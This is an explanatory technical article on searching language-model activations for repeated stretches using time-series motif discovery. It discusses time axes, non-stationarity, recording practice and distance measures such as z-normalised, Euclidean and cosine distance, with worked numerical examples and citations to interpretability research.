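# Time-series motif discovery in neural network activations

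## Activation sequences and the search for repeats

Time-series motif discovery is a family of methods for finding stretches of a long recording that nearly repeat. Data miners have used it on seismometer traces, songs and household electricity readings. It can also be applied to a language model, which computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token it processes. Arranged in order, these lists form a time series. Stretches that nearly repeat might point to computations that the network carries out repeatedly. The search algorithms are mature, but hardly anyone has tried them on neural networks.

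### From text to a table of numbers

Software splits a language model's input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each one. The model passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer has two parts. Attention lets the computation at one token use information from earlier tokens, and a small network processes each token separately. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token.

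A transformer layer adds its output to what came before it. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes the rule as

x^(ℓ+1) = x^ℓ + f^ℓ(x^ℓ),

where x^ℓ stands for the vectors of all the tokens at depth ℓ, and f^ℓ for what the next layer's attention and small network compute from them. Researchers call this running vector, to which each layer adds its output, the residual stream. By Farid's count the stack is between 6 and about 100 layers deep.

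The length of each vector, d, is fixed for a given model and is 4,096 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. A forward pass (one run of the model) over a text of n tokens therefore produces a table with n rows and d columns at each layer. Row 50 holds the activation for the fiftieth token, and column 7 holds the seventh coordinate, or dimension, for every token in order. In this Llama 3 model, a text of 2,000 tokens gives 2,000 × 4,096 = 8,192,000 numbers per layer, or about 16 megabytes at two bytes per number.

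Because attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, row 50 does not depend on anything after token 50. It therefore makes little difference whether a person or the model wrote the text, and one can collect the table after the model finishes writing. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) has a model generate up to 512 tokens, feeds the prompt and answer back in a single pass, and keeps the final-layer vectors from the last prompt token onwards, so an answer of T tokens becomes a table of T + 1 rows.

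### The table as a time series

In *The Swiss Army Knife of Time Series Data Mining*, Zhu, Gharghabi and colleagues define a time series as a sequence of real numbers, t_1 to t_n. A window of length m is a run of m consecutive values starting at position i. Each column of the activation table is a time series in this sense, with tokens in place of seconds. The whole table is d such series side by side, and a window of the table is a block of m consecutive rows.

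The goal of motif discovery is to find stretches of this table that nearly repeat. Sliding a window of m rows down the n-row table one row at a time gives n − m + 1 windows. With n = 2,000 and m = 8, that is 1,993 windows of 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers each, and just under two million pairs to compare.

Repeats are harder to find in activations than in text. Two strings of letters are either the same or not, but activations are real numbers that shift with context, so the same phrase in two places will usually produce two slightly different blocks of rows. Finding approximate repeats therefore requires a way to compare stretches, according to the documentation of STUMPY, an open-source Python library for motif discovery. STUMPY uses the matrix profile, which records how far each window is from its nearest neighbour and where that neighbour is.

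Seismology offers an example of what such a search returns. Yeh (2018), in *Towards a Near Universal Time Series Data Mining Tool*, shows two events recorded about 45 minutes apart at a station near Mammoth Lakes on one day in February 2016. Their traces nearly coincide when overlaid. The search found the pair because the two stretches resembled each other, so nobody had to describe the shape beforehand.

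### Why look at several tokens at once

The common tools for studying activations mostly examine them one at a time. A probe, for example, is a small classifier trained to predict a label, such as whether a statement is true, from an activation. Probes are still widely used. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) uses 144,000 sampled reasoning traces at each of two model sizes, and counts a probe as using information in the activations only if it clears a set margin.

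A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a trained dictionary that represents an activation as a few active features out of many. Researchers try to interpret each feature by looking at the tokens on which it is active.

Suppose a model works out 27 + 35 and, three hundred tokens later, 48 + 26, writing down its working both times. In the first sum, 7 and 5 make 12, so the model writes 2 and carries 1. In the second, 8 and 6 make 14, so it writes 4 and carries 1. The digits differ, but both times the model adds a column, finds that the total exceeds nine, writes the units digit and adds one to the next column. A probe for carrying could mark the token where this happens, but only if someone had thought to train one. An SAE might list a "carry" feature at one token and various digit features at others. Neither output groups these steps into a single sequence or shows that the sequence occurred twice.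 Finding that out would require lining up the outputs token by token and looking for repeats, which is already a motif search.

If the carrying procedure moves the activations along a similar path each time, two windows of perhaps ten rows will lie close together, and a search will return the pair without anyone having to specify carrying beforehand. This example is hypothetical.

The evidence leans slightly towards comparing windows of activations rather than single ones. Windows may still be unnecessary, because attention already folds earlier tokens into the current activation, so a single vector may hold whatever a window would add. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, compared runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that started from almost identical inputs. Distances between single activations were noisy and tracked differences in meaning poorly, and the researchers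 switched to windows of 16 tokens (8 and 32 gave similar results). They tested only one small model, and they used windows to measure how two runs drift apart rather than to find repeats within one.

Work on SAEs also shows that the order of tokens carries information that an ordinary SAE does not model. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures the signal along a feature's direction after the feature has been active. In natural documents this signal fades more slowly than in a shuffled control, and past feature activations help to reconstruct later activations. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that features for broad concepts often fire at scattered positions across a text instead of staying on from one token to the next. A method that only looks for smooth, lasting signals would miss a computation whose features fire this way.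 A window comparison could still detect it, as long as the features fire in the same order each time.

Two further results suggest that the path of activations across tokens is informative. In *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026), the path over about three words helps to predict how much effort people spend on a word, beyond what the word's improbability predicts. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) computes a score from the changes between neighbouring tokens. The score separates correct from incorrect answers on reasoning-heavy tasks, although the underlying pattern is weaker in knowledge-heavy domains. Persistence and movement are different from repetition, however, since a signal can last for twenty tokens and never recur.

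The closest thing to a motif in this literature was found by visual inspection. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains an SAE to keep some of its features similar on adjacent tokens, then plots the eight most active features over four texts joined end to end: a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question. Within the biology question, the curves are periodic, with one cycle for each multiple-choice option. A motif search should find this pattern easily. But the options also share a layout, so the plot alone doesn't show whether the model repeats a computation, such as weighing an option, or only responds to the repeated layout.

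### The steps of a search

A motif search on activations comes down to five steps, and a poor choice at any of them can spoil the result.

1. Choose the axis that counts as time. Tokens are the obvious choice, but one can also follow a single token upwards through the layers. Jaca and colleagues call the first path horizontal and the second vertical.
2. Choose a distance, a rule that turns two windows into one number, small when they are alike. Different rules respond to different things (the size of the activations, their direction, the shape of their rise and fall), so two rules can pick different pairs from the same table.
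3. Define a match. This means saying how close is close enough, and also barring the matches that carry no information. A window will often resemble itself shifted by one token.
4. Search. The window length comes in here, as does the question of which dimensions to compare, since a computation may involve only a few of the 4,096. So does the cost, which grows quickly with the length of the text.
5. Test whether the repeat belongs to the computation or to the text.

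Skipping the last step would be the easiest way to reach a false conclusion. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) compares activations from running text with those the same models produce for single tokens without context. The two kinds of activation point in very similar directions in all the models and layers examined, and the closest single-token activation often comes from the token the model has just read, or from a near match to it. Two windows over the same words are therefore likely to match regardless of what the network is doing with those words. In the example of the two sums, some of the similarity would come from the word "carry" appearing in both.

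### What researchers have tried on activations

Several groups have looked for recurring structure in activations, but most of their methods discard some or all of the tokens' order. *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sorts activations from layer 20 of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model into 64 groups and then, by repeated splitting, into 2,048. A language model acting as judge could tell a real cluster from a decoy about 97% of the time, so single activations do fall into groups that make sense. But the method ignores order entirely and would give the same clusters if the tokens' activations were shuffled first.

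Other work clusters whole steps of reasoning and keeps the order of the steps. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) cuts a model's written reasoning into steps, summarises the activations of each step, assigns each summary to a cluster, and estimates how often one cluster follows another. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) does much the same with seven clusters. Both build the summary from the product XᵀX, where X is the table of activations for a step. This product sums over tokens regardless of their order, so the summary loses any sequence within a step. In *Topology of Reasoning*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) draw a graph of the clusters that a model's reasoning passes through and count how often it returns to an earlier one. They find about five such cycles per sample in distilled reasoning models, which are trained on a stronger model's output. This is good evidence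 that reasoning models return to similar states, but it doesn't show that they repeat a path through several states.

Recurrence plots, which mark every pair of moments when a system is in nearly the same state, come closer because a repeated path appears as a diagonal line. Researchers had applied this analysis to small recurrent networks by 2016, when *Investigating echo state networks dynamics by means of recurrence analysis* appeared. In language models, *Is my model “mind blurting”?* (2026) applies it to 3,600 reasoning traces, and Jaca and colleagues report many short diagonals in the deeper layers of their model. These diagonals are near-repeats over several tokens in a transformer, and they are the best available reason to expect that a motif search would find motifs. Jaca and colleagues also traced some of the regular patterns in their plots to regular text, such as numbered suggestions.

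The search for "chunks" is the work closest in aim to motif discovery in activations. In *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) extract recurring multi-step trajectories from small recurrent networks trained on artificial letter sequences. In large language models, their chunks are patterns within a single token's activation rather than trajectories.

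The word "motif" does not reliably identify research on repeated activation sequences. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) uses "dynamical motifs" to mean building blocks of a recurrent network's behaviour, such as a resting point or a closed orbit, not matching stretches of a recording.

Research on the matrix profile has used data other than neural network activations. Yeh's 2018 thesis covers seismology, insect behaviour, music, bioinformatics, human movement, electricity use and medicine. Its closest data to activations are electrical recordings from a patient's brain, which were used to tell when the patient was looking at a face. The algorithms are still improving. *Panache* (2026) presents a search that covers every window length in one pass, and Yeh's *Matrix Profile for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) documents an open-source system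 for a standard anomaly-detection benchmark.

As of autumn 2026, searches of arXiv and the wider web for "matrix profile", "stumpy", "activation motif" and "hidden-state trajectory" turn up no paper that runs the matrix profile on transformer activations. Somebody may well have done it in a code repository or a forum post. The speed and accuracy figures for these algorithms so far all come from other kinds of data, so how well they apply to a table with 4,096 columns is an open question.

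## Which axis counts as time

Besides tokens and layers, a motif search can use the denoising steps of an image generator or the sentences in a long chain of reasoning as its time axis. Token position is the best default, mainly because the other axes usually give series too short to search. Its weakness is that activations change systematically as the text gets longer.

### Token position

The horizontal trajectory of Jaca and colleagues runs from token to token at one layer. A repeat on it means that the model went through a similar run of states at two places in the text, as in the example of the two sums. The series can be long; an answer of 16,384 tokens, for example, contains 16,377 windows of eight tokens. The same weights produce every row, so any difference between two rows comes from the tokens and their context.

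The path is far from smooth, at least at the last layer. *The Geometry of Thought*, a single-author company preprint, takes the step from each activation to the next, v_t = h_(t+1) − h_t, and measures the cosine similarity between successive steps, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average is about −0.4 in Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, whether the task is law, science, code or mathematics. The preprint suggests that attention and the small networks push in opposing directions.

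Negative similarity between consecutive steps would also arise if each activation were an independent draw from the same distribution. One step would contain +h_(t+1) and the next −h_(t+1), so the expected similarity would be about −0.5. If neighbouring activations instead have correlation ρ, and the correlation shrinks by a factor of ρ with each additional token, the expected similarity is about −(1 − ρ)/2. A measured −0.4 then corresponds to a weak correlation of ρ = 0.2. On this reading, a window of final-layer activations is a series of jumps, unlike the smooth curve of a seismogram. Two windows will match only if their jumps come in the same order, and shifting one window by a single token can ruin the match.

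### Layer depth

The vertical trajectory, which follows one token up through the layers, is short. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 32 layers, which gives 33 rows including the token's initial vector and only 26 windows of eight rows.

A repeat along the layer axis would mean that two ranges of layers do much the same thing to a token. That would be interesting, but it differs from finding a computation that recurs in a text. Each layer has its own weights, so the rule that produces the next row changes at every step, except in models that run one block of layers several times. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, neighbouring rows tend to be similar whether or not anything recurs.

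Vertical paths are more useful for comparing tokens. One can compare the 33 rows of two tokens layer by layer and measure the distance between them. Each token becomes a single vector of 33 × 4,096 = 135,168 numbers, so an ordinary nearest-neighbour search works without a sliding window. One can also keep tokens as the time axis and join several layers into one wider row, which increases memory use in proportion to the number of layers joined.

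### Measuring change along both axes

*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (May 2026) puts the two directions side by side. Write h_t^l for the activation at generated token t and layer l, where layer 0 is the token's initial vector. The study defines

Δ_time[t, l] = ‖h_t^l − h_(t−1)^l‖

Δ_layer[t, l] = ‖h_t^l − h_t^(l−1)‖,

where ‖·‖ is straight-line length. The first measures how far the activation moves between neighbouring tokens at one layer, and the second how far it moves between neighbouring layers at one token.

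The researchers first compared Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model (one trained to write out its working at length), with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. They rescaled every answer to a common length and subtracted the average for incorrect answers from the average for correct ones. In the reasoning model, both time-wise and layer-wise changes tended to be larger in correct answers, especially near the end. The time-wise gap appeared across many of the higher layers, and the layer-wise gap appeared in a few. In the Llama model, the gaps were small everywhere.

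They then combined the two measures into one score per answer. At each token the score weights the layers by their layer-wise change, takes the weighted average of the time-wise changes, and finally averages over tokens:

score = (1/(T − 1)) Σ_t Σ_l W[t, l] · Δ_time[t, l].

The weights W[t, l] come from a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one, giving the largest numbers the most weight. The sums leave out layer 0, where a change from one token to the next only reflects that the tokens are different.

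The tests covered five reasoning models, with between 1.7 and 20 billion parameters, and two others. On 500 competition mathematics problems, the score for Qwen3-1.7B ranked a random correct answer above a random incorrect one 78% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. An unweighted average of the time-wise changes reached 72%, and an average of the layer-wise changes reached 59%. Swapping the roles of the two measures lowered the score's result from 78% to 35%. Preferring shorter answers worked as well as the score for Qwen3-1.7B, which makes the 78% less impressive, although in Qwen3-4B the score still had some predictive power among answers of similar length. For gpt-oss-20b, the score reached only 60%.

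These results favour the horizontal axis and also show that the choice of layer matters. In most settings tested, weighting only the layer with the largest change at each token gave the same result as the softmax to four decimal places, so the softmax in effect picked one layer per token.

A motif search could also use the size of the time-wise changes at a fixed layer, which is one number per token instead of 4,096. That would take little computation, but the series would leave out the direction of each change, so quite different computations could produce the same curve.

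### Denoising steps

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. It runs the same network at every step, with the step number as one of the inputs, so each layer produces a series of activations over denoising time. A repeat within the series for one image would mean the network made a similar change at two stages of the process.

Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, studied activations across the 50 denoising steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5. A five-step window would give 46 windows, but these are less varied than their number suggests, because after the first 10 to 15 steps the activations differ mainly in scale. The researchers kept only six of the 50 steps. Even between these widely spaced steps, copying the previous activation and rescaling each coordinate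 explains 57% of the variance of the later ones, and a fitted linear rule explains 67%. A motif search on the raw series would therefore mostly return neighbouring steps.

They subtracted what the linear rule predicts and trained an SAE on the remainder. To test this, they switched the text prompt partway through generation, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known steps. A simple classifier then predicted the step from the change in the SAE's features. It was right 45% of the time, compared with 31% for an SAE trained on the raw series and 25% for guessing. Removing what carries over from the previous step therefore makes it easier to see when something new happened. A motif search along tokens could use the same idea, though nobody seems to have tried it.

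Denoising series are better for comparing different positions than for comparing parts of a single series. At the layer that Yeung and colleagues recorded, each image has an 8 × 8 grid of positions, each with its own six-step series, so 50,000 images give 3.2 million series. If two positions have matching series, they went through the same changes at the same steps. As with vertical paths, the task is to compare whole short series, so sliding windows add little.

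### Sentences and reasoning steps

The last candidate treats each sentence, or each step of an argument, as one unit of time. A repeat would mean that the model made the same kinds of move in the same order, such as setting up an equation, solving it and checking the result. This is closer to what people usually mean by a reasoning pattern, and it works well despite differences in wording, since a check counts as one step whether it takes 15 tokens or 40.

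With one step per sentence, the series is much shorter than the text. At 20 tokens to a sentence, a 512-token answer gives about 25 steps and a 16,384-token answer about 800, so only long reasoning traces have many steps to search. The rules for cutting the text into pieces and turning each piece into a single vector can also create or destroy repeats. Averaging, for instance, loses the order of tokens within a sentence, as do the summaries of reasoning steps described earlier. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), for example, model sentence-by-sentence activations as a drift with random noise that switches between regimes.

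### Why early and late stretches differ

A series is stationary if its statistical properties stay the same from beginning to end. Comparing a window near the start of a text with one near the end assumes something close to this, because the same computation has to leave similar activations in both places. But the activation at token 1,000 can draw on a hundred times as much context as the one at token 10. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) measured the consequences in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that both models' activations are clearly non-stationary.

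They began with intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions that the activations occupy. They took the activation at position t from many different texts, scaled each to length one, and computed

d_eff(t) = 1 / (average squared cosine similarity between two different texts).

This measure equals k when the activations spread evenly over k perpendicular directions. It rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly flat when the researchers shuffled the positions within each text.

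The formula also implies that activations from unrelated texts resemble each other more at early positions than at late ones. As a hypothetical example, if d_eff rose from 25 to 100, the typical similarity between unrelated activations would fall from about 0.2 to 0.1. A motif search with a fixed similarity threshold would therefore return more coincidental matches near the start of a text than near the end.

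The second measurement was autocorrelation, here the cosine similarity between a token's activation and those 5 to 20 tokens earlier. In a stationary series this would depend only on the gap between the two tokens. In both models it also depends on where in the text they are. (Autocorrelation also makes overlapping windows match each other, which is a separate problem.)

Finally, they measured how well a weighted sum of earlier activations can reconstruct the current one. With 500 tokens of context, it captured up to 80% of the variance. Some of this would occur even if the activations were unrelated. Any 500 independent vectors span 500 of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, and would capture about 22% of the variance of a vector pointing in a random direction (12% in Llama, which has 4,096 dimensions). Most of the 80% needs another explanation, and dependence on context is the obvious one.

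Suppose an activation is the sum of two perpendicular parts, one for the current computation and one for the context so far. If the model carries a digit at token 40 and again at token 1,500, the computation part may be the same both times, but the context part has changed. The squared distance between the two windows adds up the differences in both parts. If the context part is large, the search will rank pairs of windows that are close together in the text, or that share a topic, above pairs that share a computation. Subtracting each window's average removes a context part that stays constant within the window, but it doesn't help if context changes how the model represents the computation itself.

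The harder case occurs in an experiment by Park and colleagues, which Lubana and colleagues repeat. Each cell of a 3 × 3 grid holds an unrelated word, such as "apple" or "car". The model reads the words visited by a random walk of 500 tokens across the grid, so each word typically appears dozens of times. After enough of the walk, the activations for the nine words form the shape of the grid. Because the model learns the layout along the way, the activations for an early "apple" and a late one relate differently to those for the other eight words.

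How badly this hurts a motif search is unknown. The measurements are averages over many texts and don't follow any particular computation from early to late. The problem may also be smaller in deeper layers. Lubana and colleagues worked mostly on layers near the middle of each model, where they trained a tool that splits an activation into a part predictable from context and a new part. The predictable part was larger there, but not at layer 26 of Llama's 32. They suspect that deeper layers drop context that isn't needed to predict the next word.

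Searching only the new part should remove much of the drift. But the new part may mostly reflect the token just read, in which case the search would find repeated words.

A quick check is to place the same ten-token passage after 50, 500 and 1,500 tokens of unrelated text and measure the distances between the copies' activations. If the copies are as far apart as unrelated windows, the search cannot find repeats across that gap, and comparing windows from similar positions in different texts makes more sense.

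### Recording the activations

A few decisions made when recording activations prevent false matches that are hard to spot later. The first follows existing practice, while the others follow from how attention and windows work, and no published comparison has tested them for motif search.

- **Record prompt and answer together by teacher forcing.** Teacher forcing means running the model over a finished text in a single pass, as described earlier. It is best to save the token numbers as well as the text, because splitting the text into tokens a second time can give different tokens. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* leaves the prompt out of its trajectories. For a motif search the prompt is worth keeping, with a label on each row, since a match between prompt and answer often just means that the model copied something.
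- **Run each document separately, and bar windows that cross a boundary.** If several documents share one pass, attention can carry information from one into the next. Joining the tables afterwards is fine, but each join creates m − 1 windows that are part one document and part another. For 100 documents of 500 tokens and a window of 8, that is 693 of 49,993 windows, or 1.4%. With a window of 64 it is 12%.
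- **Treat the first token separately.** It has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its activation depends on nothing but itself. Many models put the same marker at the start of every text, and the first row is then identical in every document apart from rounding. A search across documents would report it as a perfect match. The first activation is also often much larger than the rest, which can distort any average or scale computed from the whole table. The simplest solution is to feed the token to the model as usual and drop its row before computing anything.
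- **Store each row's position in its document.** If nearly all the members of a motif set come from the first 20 tokens of their texts, the likeliest explanation is that early activations resemble each other anyway. Comparing the set with random windows from the same positions will show whether it is any tighter than that.

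## How to measure the distance between two stretches of activations

Most motif-discovery software rescales every window before comparing it, so that it compares only the curves' shapes. This default suits sensor recordings better than activations. For activations, it is safer to remove a few dimensions with extreme values, subtract the average activation, and then use cosine distance, which compares directions. Nobody seems to have compared distances for motif search on activations, so this advice is based on algebra, measurements of activations, and experience with other data.

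### Three distances

Take two windows A and B, each with m rows and d columns, and write a_(t,k) for the value of dimension k at step t of window A. The Euclidean distance is

D_E = √( Σ_t Σ_k (a_(t,k) − b_(t,k))² ).

It ignores nothing, which can be a drawback. In a single dimension, let μ be a window's mean, σ its standard deviation, and r the correlation between the two curves. The squared distance then splits exactly into three parts:

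m · [ (μ_a − μ_b)² + (σ_a − σ_b)² + 2σ_aσ_b(1 − r) ].

These are the differences in level, in amplitude and in shape.

Z-normalisation subtracts each window's mean and divides by its standard deviation, one dimension at a time. Both means become 0 and both standard deviations become 1, so only the shape part remains:

d_z = √(2m(1 − r)).

For m = 8, this gives 0 for curves of identical shape, 4 for uncorrelated curves and about 5.7 for mirror images. The values grow with m, so distances at different window lengths aren't directly comparable. For several dimensions, *Discovering Leitmotifs in Multidimensional Time Series* (2024) computes the distance for each dimension and adds the results. Adding the squared distances instead gives 2md(1 − r̄), where r̄ is the average correlation across dimensions. Every dimension therefore counts equally, however little its values vary.

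The cosine distance between two windows adds up the differences in direction at each step:

D_cos = Σ_t (1 − cos(a_t, b_t)),

where a_t is the whole activation at step t. It ignores how long each activation vector is. Z-normalisation rescales the columns of a window, while cosine distance in effect rescales its rows. If one scales every row to length one beforehand, the squared Euclidean distance equals exactly 2D_cos, so any program that searches by plain Euclidean distance can also search by cosine distance.

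Jaca and colleagues mainly used cosine distance, with an optional variant that averages the activations in each window before comparing them. Averaging may be fine for tracking how two runs drift apart, but it ignores the order of the steps, so a window and its reversal have a distance of zero. A motif search should instead sum the distances between corresponding steps. All three distances compare steps by their position in the window, so finding repeats that run at different speeds requires dynamic time warping (DTW), which can stretch time.

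### Why data miners normalise

A thermometer may read two degrees too high, or an amplifier may have its gain set to twice the usual value, without any change in the process under study. *Efficient Discovery of Variable-length Time Series Motifs with Large Length Range* (2018) makes the usual argument that people are often looking for similar shapes, so a match shouldn't depend on offset or amplitude. The z-normalised distance removes both. *Motiflets* (2022) adopts it "like all prior work", and the example in STUMPY's *Analyzing Motifs and Anomalies with STUMP* uses a function that returns it.

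The assumption can fail even on ordinary recordings. In tests on 96 real-world series, normalisation harmed motif discovery in more than half the cases by returning motifs that were not meaningful. The check for whether motifs were meaningful used labels for the state of the system, such as "walking". Van Wesenbeeck, Yurtman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Quantitative Evaluation of Motif Sets in Time Series* that a motif set passes if all its members lie in stretches with the same label. They add that such labels can't evaluate motif discovery directly, because a labelled stretch of walking is not a single occurrence of a pattern. The result is therefore good evidence that normalisation can mix up different states, but weaker evidence about whether it finds the right repeats within one state.

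One compromise is to subtract the mean without rescaling the amplitude. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) chooses between this and full z-normalisation for each dataset, based on which performs better in validation.

### Level and magnitude in activations

If one window of activations sits higher than another in some dimension, the model computed that difference, whereas in sensor data it could be a calibration error. Z-normalisation removes such differences in level, but a linear probe depends on them because it compares a weighted sum of the coordinates with a threshold. For example, if some direction stays high for a whole window because the text is in French, z-normalising the window removes that signal.

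Subtracting the window's mean is enough to remove a level that only reflects topic or position. Also dividing by the standard deviation needs its own justification.

Z-normalisation also depends on the choice of coordinates. Llama and similar models apply a normalisation called RMSNorm to the input of each attention block and each small network. It scales the vector h to a fixed length:

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖.

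The full version also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, but *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) notes that one can absorb this scale into the weights that follow. One could then rotate the residual stream and adjust the weights to compensate, without changing the model's outputs. The rotation would preserve all Euclidean and cosine distances but change the z-normalised ones, so two models that compute the same thing could give different motifs.

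Whether to keep the length of an activation vector is less clear. RMSNorm removes it before every block, which is a reason to use cosine distance. But Jaca and colleagues point out that the residual stream still carries it forward. A long vector also changes direction less than a short one when a layer adds an output of a given size.

The evidence that an activation's length is informative is mixed. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a tool that turns each activation into a written description, and asked which tokens' descriptions would mention a threat, such as an instruction planted in a document. For Gemma-3-12B on one set of prompt-hijacking transcripts, activation length ranked a relevant token above an irrelevant one 72% of the time, the best of thirteen signals. Within individual transcripts, the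 figure was only 52%, against 50% for guessing. Relevant tokens tended to have longer activations in eight of the fourteen combinations of model and dataset, and shorter ones in the other six. Length seems to carry some information, but most of it doesn't help distinguish tokens within the same text.

### Near-flat dimensions in short windows

Suppose one dimension takes the values 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 over four tokens in one window and 1, 2, 1, 2 in another. The means are 0.015 and 1.5, and the standard deviations are 0.005 and 0.5. After z-normalisation, both windows become −1, 1, −1, 1, so the distance between them is zero. The Euclidean distance between the original values is about 3.1.

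Z-normalisation magnifies small movements, which is a problem when they are only rounding error. In bfloat16, a two-byte number format common in language models, neighbouring values around 5 are about 0.03 apart. If a dimension stays near 5 and flips between two neighbouring values, its movement is only rounding error, yet z-normalisation gives it as much weight as a dimension that swings from −5 to 5.

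The same thing happens with sensor data. *Implications of Z-normalization in the matrix profile* points out that two flat, noisy windows get a high distance even though they look alike. *Evaluation of k-means time series clustering based on z-normalization and NP-Free* (2024) lists amplified noise in flat series among the drawbacks of z-normalisation.

With thousands of dimensions, this noise can hide a real match. Suppose 1,000 of 4,096 dimensions follow the computation, with a correlation of 0.9 between two windows, and the other 3,096 are nearly flat and uncorrelated. The average correlation is then 0.22, and the z-normalised distance is only 12% smaller than for two unrelated windows. If the levels and amplitudes match, the Euclidean distance is 68% smaller, because the flat dimensions add almost nothing to it.

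Windows of 4 to 16 tokens make matters worse. Fixing the mean and the standard deviation leaves m − 2 free numbers per dimension, which is only two when m = 4. For independent, normally distributed values, the correlation between two four-step windows is equally likely to fall anywhere from −1 to 1, so 5% of unrelated pairs exceed 0.9. At eight steps the share is about 0.1%. (Some methods also remove a straight-line trend from each window, which would leave one free number out of four.)

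There are three remedies:

- **Correct for noise.** Suppose two windows contain the same curve plus independent noise of variance σ_n², and the total variance of each is σ². Their expected correlation is then about 1 − σ_n²/σ², so noise alone contributes about 2mσ_n²/σ² to the squared distance, and one can subtract that amount. Using the larger of the two windows' variances for σ² keeps the correction small unless both windows are flat. On activations, someone would first have to decide what counts as noise. One estimate is how much the activations for a passage vary when the same passage follows different unrelated texts.
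- **Set a minimum variance.** One can leave out a dimension wherever its standard deviation within the window falls below, say, a tenth of its standard deviation over the whole corpus. Dividing by the larger of the two values is a gentler version. This is easy to do, but the threshold is arbitrary and can change which pair comes out on top.
- **Don't normalise.** An algorithm called AAMP computes the matrix profile for plain Euclidean distance, and tests on real data found it very efficient. This is the simplest remedy for activations, although it leaves the search exposed to very large dimensions.

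### A few very large dimensions

In many language models, a few dimensions take extremely large values at a few tokens, which researchers call massive activations. Sun and colleagues studied them in Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The values are often several orders of magnitude larger than typical ones, and the affected dimensions jump together in nearly fixed proportions.

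The jump usually comes from a small network in an early layer. The large values then persist in the residual stream until a late layer adds nearly the same values with the opposite sign. In Qwen3-8B they appear at layer 7 and disappear in the last two of its 36 layers, so they are present at most of the depths anyone would want to search. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the jump to a single dimension in the input to that network, whose position is fixed for each model.

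The first token of a text nearly always produces massive activations. When Sun and colleagues put each item of a model's vocabulary in first position, more than 98% of the items produced them in all seven models. Dropping the first row, as recommended earlier, removes these activations, but delimiters such as full stops and newlines can also produce them, and delimiters occur throughout a text.

Sun and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model, whose largest activation value was 3,818. If two eight-token windows from such a model, with 4,096 dimensions per token, differ by 1 in every coordinate, the Euclidean distance between them is about 181. If one window also contains 3,818 where the other has a value near zero, the distance is more than 3,800. In practice, a window with an affected newline at its third token could only match other windows with one in the same position.

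Cosine distance reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. After the jump, the activations of affected tokens all point in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities close to 1 in Llama 2 7B. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found the same stability across inputs and layers in Qwen3-4B. That model doesn't add a start token, so a shared start token can't explain the agreement. Two unrelated windows with an affected newline at the same step therefore have a distance near zero at that step. If the other seven steps are unrelated, the pair looks about an eighth closer than it should, and a search for the closest pair will favour these accidental matches.

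Z-normalisation copes best with this problem. The large values affect only a few dimensions, and each dimension counts equally.

Not every model has massive activations. In further training runs by Sun and colleagues, also normalising the output of each block reduced the largest value from 3,818 to 520, and another normalisation scheme reduced it to 92. Neither change made the model worse at predicting text. Plotting the largest values at the chosen layer is therefore worthwhile before choosing a distance.

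### A shared direction

The average activation can also be large compared with the differences between activations, so that even unrelated ones point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy. This shared average distorts cosine distance. It does not affect Euclidean distance, because it cancels when one vector is subtracted from the other.

Suppose every activation is the sum of a common vector of length 2 and an individual part perpendicular to it. If two tokens have unrelated (perpendicular) individual parts of length 0.5, their cosine similarity is 4/4.25, or 0.94. If two other tokens have closely related individual parts of length 2, with a cosine of 0.8, their overall similarity is (4 + 3.2)/8, or 0.90. The search would rank the unrelated pair higher because both of its activations lie near the average.

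Subtracting the average changes the two similarities to 0 and 0.8, which is the right order. Euclidean distance also ranks the wrong pair as closer (0.7 against 1.3), but that is because short individual parts can't be far apart, which subtracting the average doesn't change.

The size of the shared part is easy to measure by averaging the cosine similarity between the activations of randomly chosen tokens from different texts. It is best to do this separately for early and late positions.

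### Comparing the repairs

**Subtracting the mean** takes almost no compute. The mean should come from many texts, and from similar positions if it changes with position. Subtracting the mean of a single short text may remove part of the computation one is looking for.

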